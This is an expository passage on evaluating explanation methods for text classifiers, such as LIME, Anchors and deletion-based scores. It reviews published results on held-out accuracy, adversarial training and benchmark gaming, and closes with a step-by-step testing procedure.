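The newsgroup classifier that scored 94.0% on held-out posts is the best-known case of correct weights exposing a bad decision rule. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, and it got only 57.3% right, barely better than guessing. They then trained a second classifier after removing many of the words that would not generalise. It scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

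The gain of 11.7 points after cleaning is better evidence of how much the classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host" than the fall from 94.0% to 57.3%, because the classifiers before and after cleaning were tested on the same web pages. The fall could also come from differences between web pages and newsgroup posts other than their headers.

People without expertise in machine learning could also use the explanations to improve the classifier. Ten online workers each saw explanations of ten posts and marked words to remove, and new workers repeated this for the retrained classifiers in two more rounds. They removed about 200 words on average, in less than 11 minutes altogether, and accuracy on the web pages rose. This worked because people could recognise which words to remove. If a classifier relied on a subtle difference in how often ordinary words occur, correct weights would help them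 much less.

### Judging trust by removing words

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users who know that certain words are unreliable. They declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, removed them from each book or DVD review, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if the classifier's label changed. They compared these results with the judgements of simulated users who had a LIME explanation but did not run the classifier. These users subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy words and distrusted the prediction if this changed the prediction of LIME's linear model.

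The score was F1, which is high only if users trust most of the trustworthy predictions and few of the others. Across four kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews, LIME scored 92 to 97, a gradient-based method 82 to 94, greedy removal 45 to 58, and random lists of words about 14.

The gap between LIME and both greedy removal and random lists is partly due to the rules users followed. Those two methods provide no weights, so their users rejected a prediction if the explanation contained even one untrustworthy word. A random list of ten words contains no untrustworthy words only $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, of the time, so users of random lists rejected nearly everything. The comparison with the gradient-based method is fairer because its users followed the same rule as LIME's, although a test based on deleting words still favours LIME.

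### An early test of LIME's top word

In *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020), Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues deleted the word with the highest LIME rank from each text and measured accuracy again. The accuracy of FastText, a simple classifier based on word vectors, fell from 86.7% to about 84.8% on SST-2. On Yelp it rose slightly, from 93.1% to between 93.2% and 93.4%.

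Redundancy could explain the Yelp result. The reviews average 139 words, compared with 18 for SST-2, so other words can still support the label after the top-weighted word is deleted. Wrong weights could explain the result equally well, because deleting an irrelevant word has no effect either. Accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations, and it can hide changed predictions, since it stays the same when deletions correct one prediction and make another wrong. Desai and colleagues also compared samples of the texts with the full test sets, so differences of a few tenths of a point on Yelp may be due to chance.

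A second experiment included random deletions and a bidirectional LSTM. On Yelp, the LSTM's accuracy was 96.0% after deleting one random word and 93.8% after deleting LIME's top word. For FastText, the figures were 92.3% and 92.1%. Long reviews therefore don't always protect a classifier from losing one word. The difference may be smaller for FastText because it relies on more words, or because LIME's weights for it are worse. Comparing the top word's weight with the fall in probability for each review would help decide between these explanations. If both are 0.03, the weight is right and the word matters little. If the weight is 0.3 and the probability doesn't fall, the weight is wrong for single deletions, and deleting the top words together would show whether redundancy is the cause.

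### Anchors: words that hold the decision in place

Anchors, the method compared with LIME earlier, looks for words that keep the label the same instead of words whose removal flips it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call its 95% threshold a minimum precision. They also measure coverage, which is how often a random variant $z$ of the text contains all the words in the anchor $A$:

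$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \Pr\bigl(\hat y(z) = \hat y(x) \mid A \subseteq z\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \Pr(A \subseteq z).$$

For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad". In the paper, the program replaces the other words with words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. To find an anchor, it starts with an empty set, adds one word at a time and keeps the ten best candidates. For each candidate, it samples enough variants to determine with confidence whether the precision is high enough. It then returns the anchor with the highest coverage it finds.

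In the linear classifier, every flipping set must delete at least one word from each anchor. Suppose each word outside the anchor is deleted half the time. The word with +0.8 is an anchor by itself, because the log-odds can't fall below 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 while it is present. Its precision is 1 and its coverage is 0.5. The words with +0.5 and +0.3 also form an anchor, with a coverage of 0.25. Both flipping sets therefore contain the +0.8 word and one of the other two.

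Anchors also give some information about robustness. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an income prediction, made with a probability of 0.57, that almost any change to the data altered. Its anchor needed nine conditions. A long anchor therefore suggests that a prediction may be fragile, but a short one does not prove that it is robust. With a precision of 0.95, one variant in twenty can still change the label, and a search could find one quickly. An anchor also doesn't cover typos in its own words.

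In a study, 26 students used explanations to predict a model's output. When they chose to answer, they were right at least 93% of the time with one anchor and between 57.5% and 98.1% of the time with one LIME explanation, depending on the task. But they answered only 25–43% of the questions with an anchor, compared with 54–89% with LIME. Anchors made it clearer when an explanation did not apply. The tasks involved tables of personal data and questions about images, so the result may not carry over to text classification.

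### Whether robust training makes explanations more faithful

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) claim that adversarial training makes a classifier easier to explain as well as more robust. They trained on texts altered by a search for synonym replacements that fool the classifier. For BERT on IMDB reviews, this training lowered that search's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7%. On Yelp, however, the success rate of TextFooler, another word-replacement search, rose from 55.9% to 57.9%.

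They then deleted up to ten of LIME's top words from each text and calculated the AOPC, apparently in percentage points:

| Classifier | IMDB | Film-review sentences | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

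The scores rose in all six comparisons, but each comparison is between two different classifiers. The highest attainable score can differ between classifiers, as normalised AOPC showed, so a rise need not mean better weights. Yoo and Qi report no scores for random deletions, which would have revealed part of this effect.

RoBERTa's scores are also suspicious. It is hard to believe that deleting up to ten words from a short sentence barely affects a classifier with 87.5% accuracy, though Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. One of their BERT classifiers, trained with back-translated texts, scored 0.39 on the same sentences, while the other four scored between 32 and 35. An error in the software seems more likely than a real difference of this size.

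Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a raw score may have little to do with the explanation. They added a detector that recognises whether a text is intact, contains only the highlighted words, or lacks them. Intact texts go to the original classifier. If the highlighted words are missing, the system gives the predicted label a probability of zero. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for intact texts. With the detector, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. The detector was added deliberately, but adversarial training can also change how a classifier responds to damaged text.

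Crothers and colleagues tested the claim with 32 adversarially trained classifiers, covering four datasets, four attacks, and two models, BERT and RoBERTa. They masked words in order of their Integrated Gradients weights until the label flipped. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the average share of words masked, so it is higher when labels flip sooner. They conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect.

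After adversarial training, fidelity on unaltered texts rose for all 16 classifiers trained on the two datasets of toxic comments, but for only 7 of the 16 trained on film reviews and tweets about climate change. The rise for toxic comments is not good evidence that the explanations improved, however. Before adversarial training, RoBERTa's label stayed the same throughout the masking for 86% of Wikipedia comments, compared with 9% for BERT, although the two were about equally accurate. About 91% of these comments were not toxic, and deleting words from a harmless comment should not normally make it toxic. A low fidelity score can therefore be a sign of robustness, and the rise after training may mean that masking more easily causes the classifiers to mislabel comments.

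Adversarial training may still improve explanations in some cases. It may also make them worse, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns for data other than images. A fair test would be to train several classifiers with and without adversarial training and compare how accurately each one's weights predict the effects of deletions, relative to all-zero weights.

### A procedure for one classifier

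The following order keeps the tests from influencing each other. The numbers suit a classifier that returns probabilities and is cheap to run.

1. **Fix the classifier and the question.** Record the model version, any prompt and the decision threshold. Decide which removals the weights should predict, how to remove words, and what error is acceptable.
2. **Draw the samples.** Take about 400 texts at random from those the classifier will meet in use, including ones it gets wrong. Add a separate set from another source, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with web pages. Measure accuracy on both.
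3. **Measure the noise.** Send some unaltered texts several times and record any changes in the output. If the explanation method samples at random, run it 30 times on a few texts.
4. **Calculate the weights and write down their predictions.** For each text, record the predicted flipping set and the expected change for every planned deletion before running any of them.
5. **Test the weights.** Delete the top words one at a time, then in pairs, then in random groups. Compare the changes with the predictions, in probability and in log-odds. Calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency, along with the scores of at least ten random orders for each text. Count how often the label flips when predicted, earlier or later.
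6. **Test the decision.** On the texts that the classifier labels correctly, measure the flip rate under random typos, synonyms and paraphrases. Then search for a failing edit with a fixed budget, such as 1,000 queries per text, and check that the correct label of each successful edit is unchanged. The search should not use the weights under test, because wrong weights would direct it to unimportant words and make the decision look robust.
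7. **Test the explanation again.** Take edits that barely change the probability, match each word to its counterpart, and recalculate the weights. If they have changed, repeat the deletions on the edited text.
8. **Combine the results for each text.** Count the correctly labelled texts in each of the four combinations. Separate totals are not enough: if the weights pass for 75% of texts and the decision passes for 60%, the share that passes both tests could be anywhere from 35% to 60%.
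9. **Calculate intervals.** Resample whole texts, because deletions from the same text are not independent. With 400 texts, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 100 texts, it is about 10. To compare two explanation methods, use the difference between their scores on each text.

With LIME's default of 5,000 samples, these steps take more than 6,000 queries per text, or about 2.5 million for 400 texts. If that is too many, it is better to reduce the number of texts before the search budget, since using fewer texts only widens the intervals.

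The report should give accuracy before and after the edits, the weights' error next to the error of all-zero weights, and each deletion score next to its random baseline. It should also state the allowed edits, the query budget, and the attack success rate before and after the label check. It should include examples of early and late flips, and of texts with both wrong weights and a fragile decision, so readers can see which words were involved.
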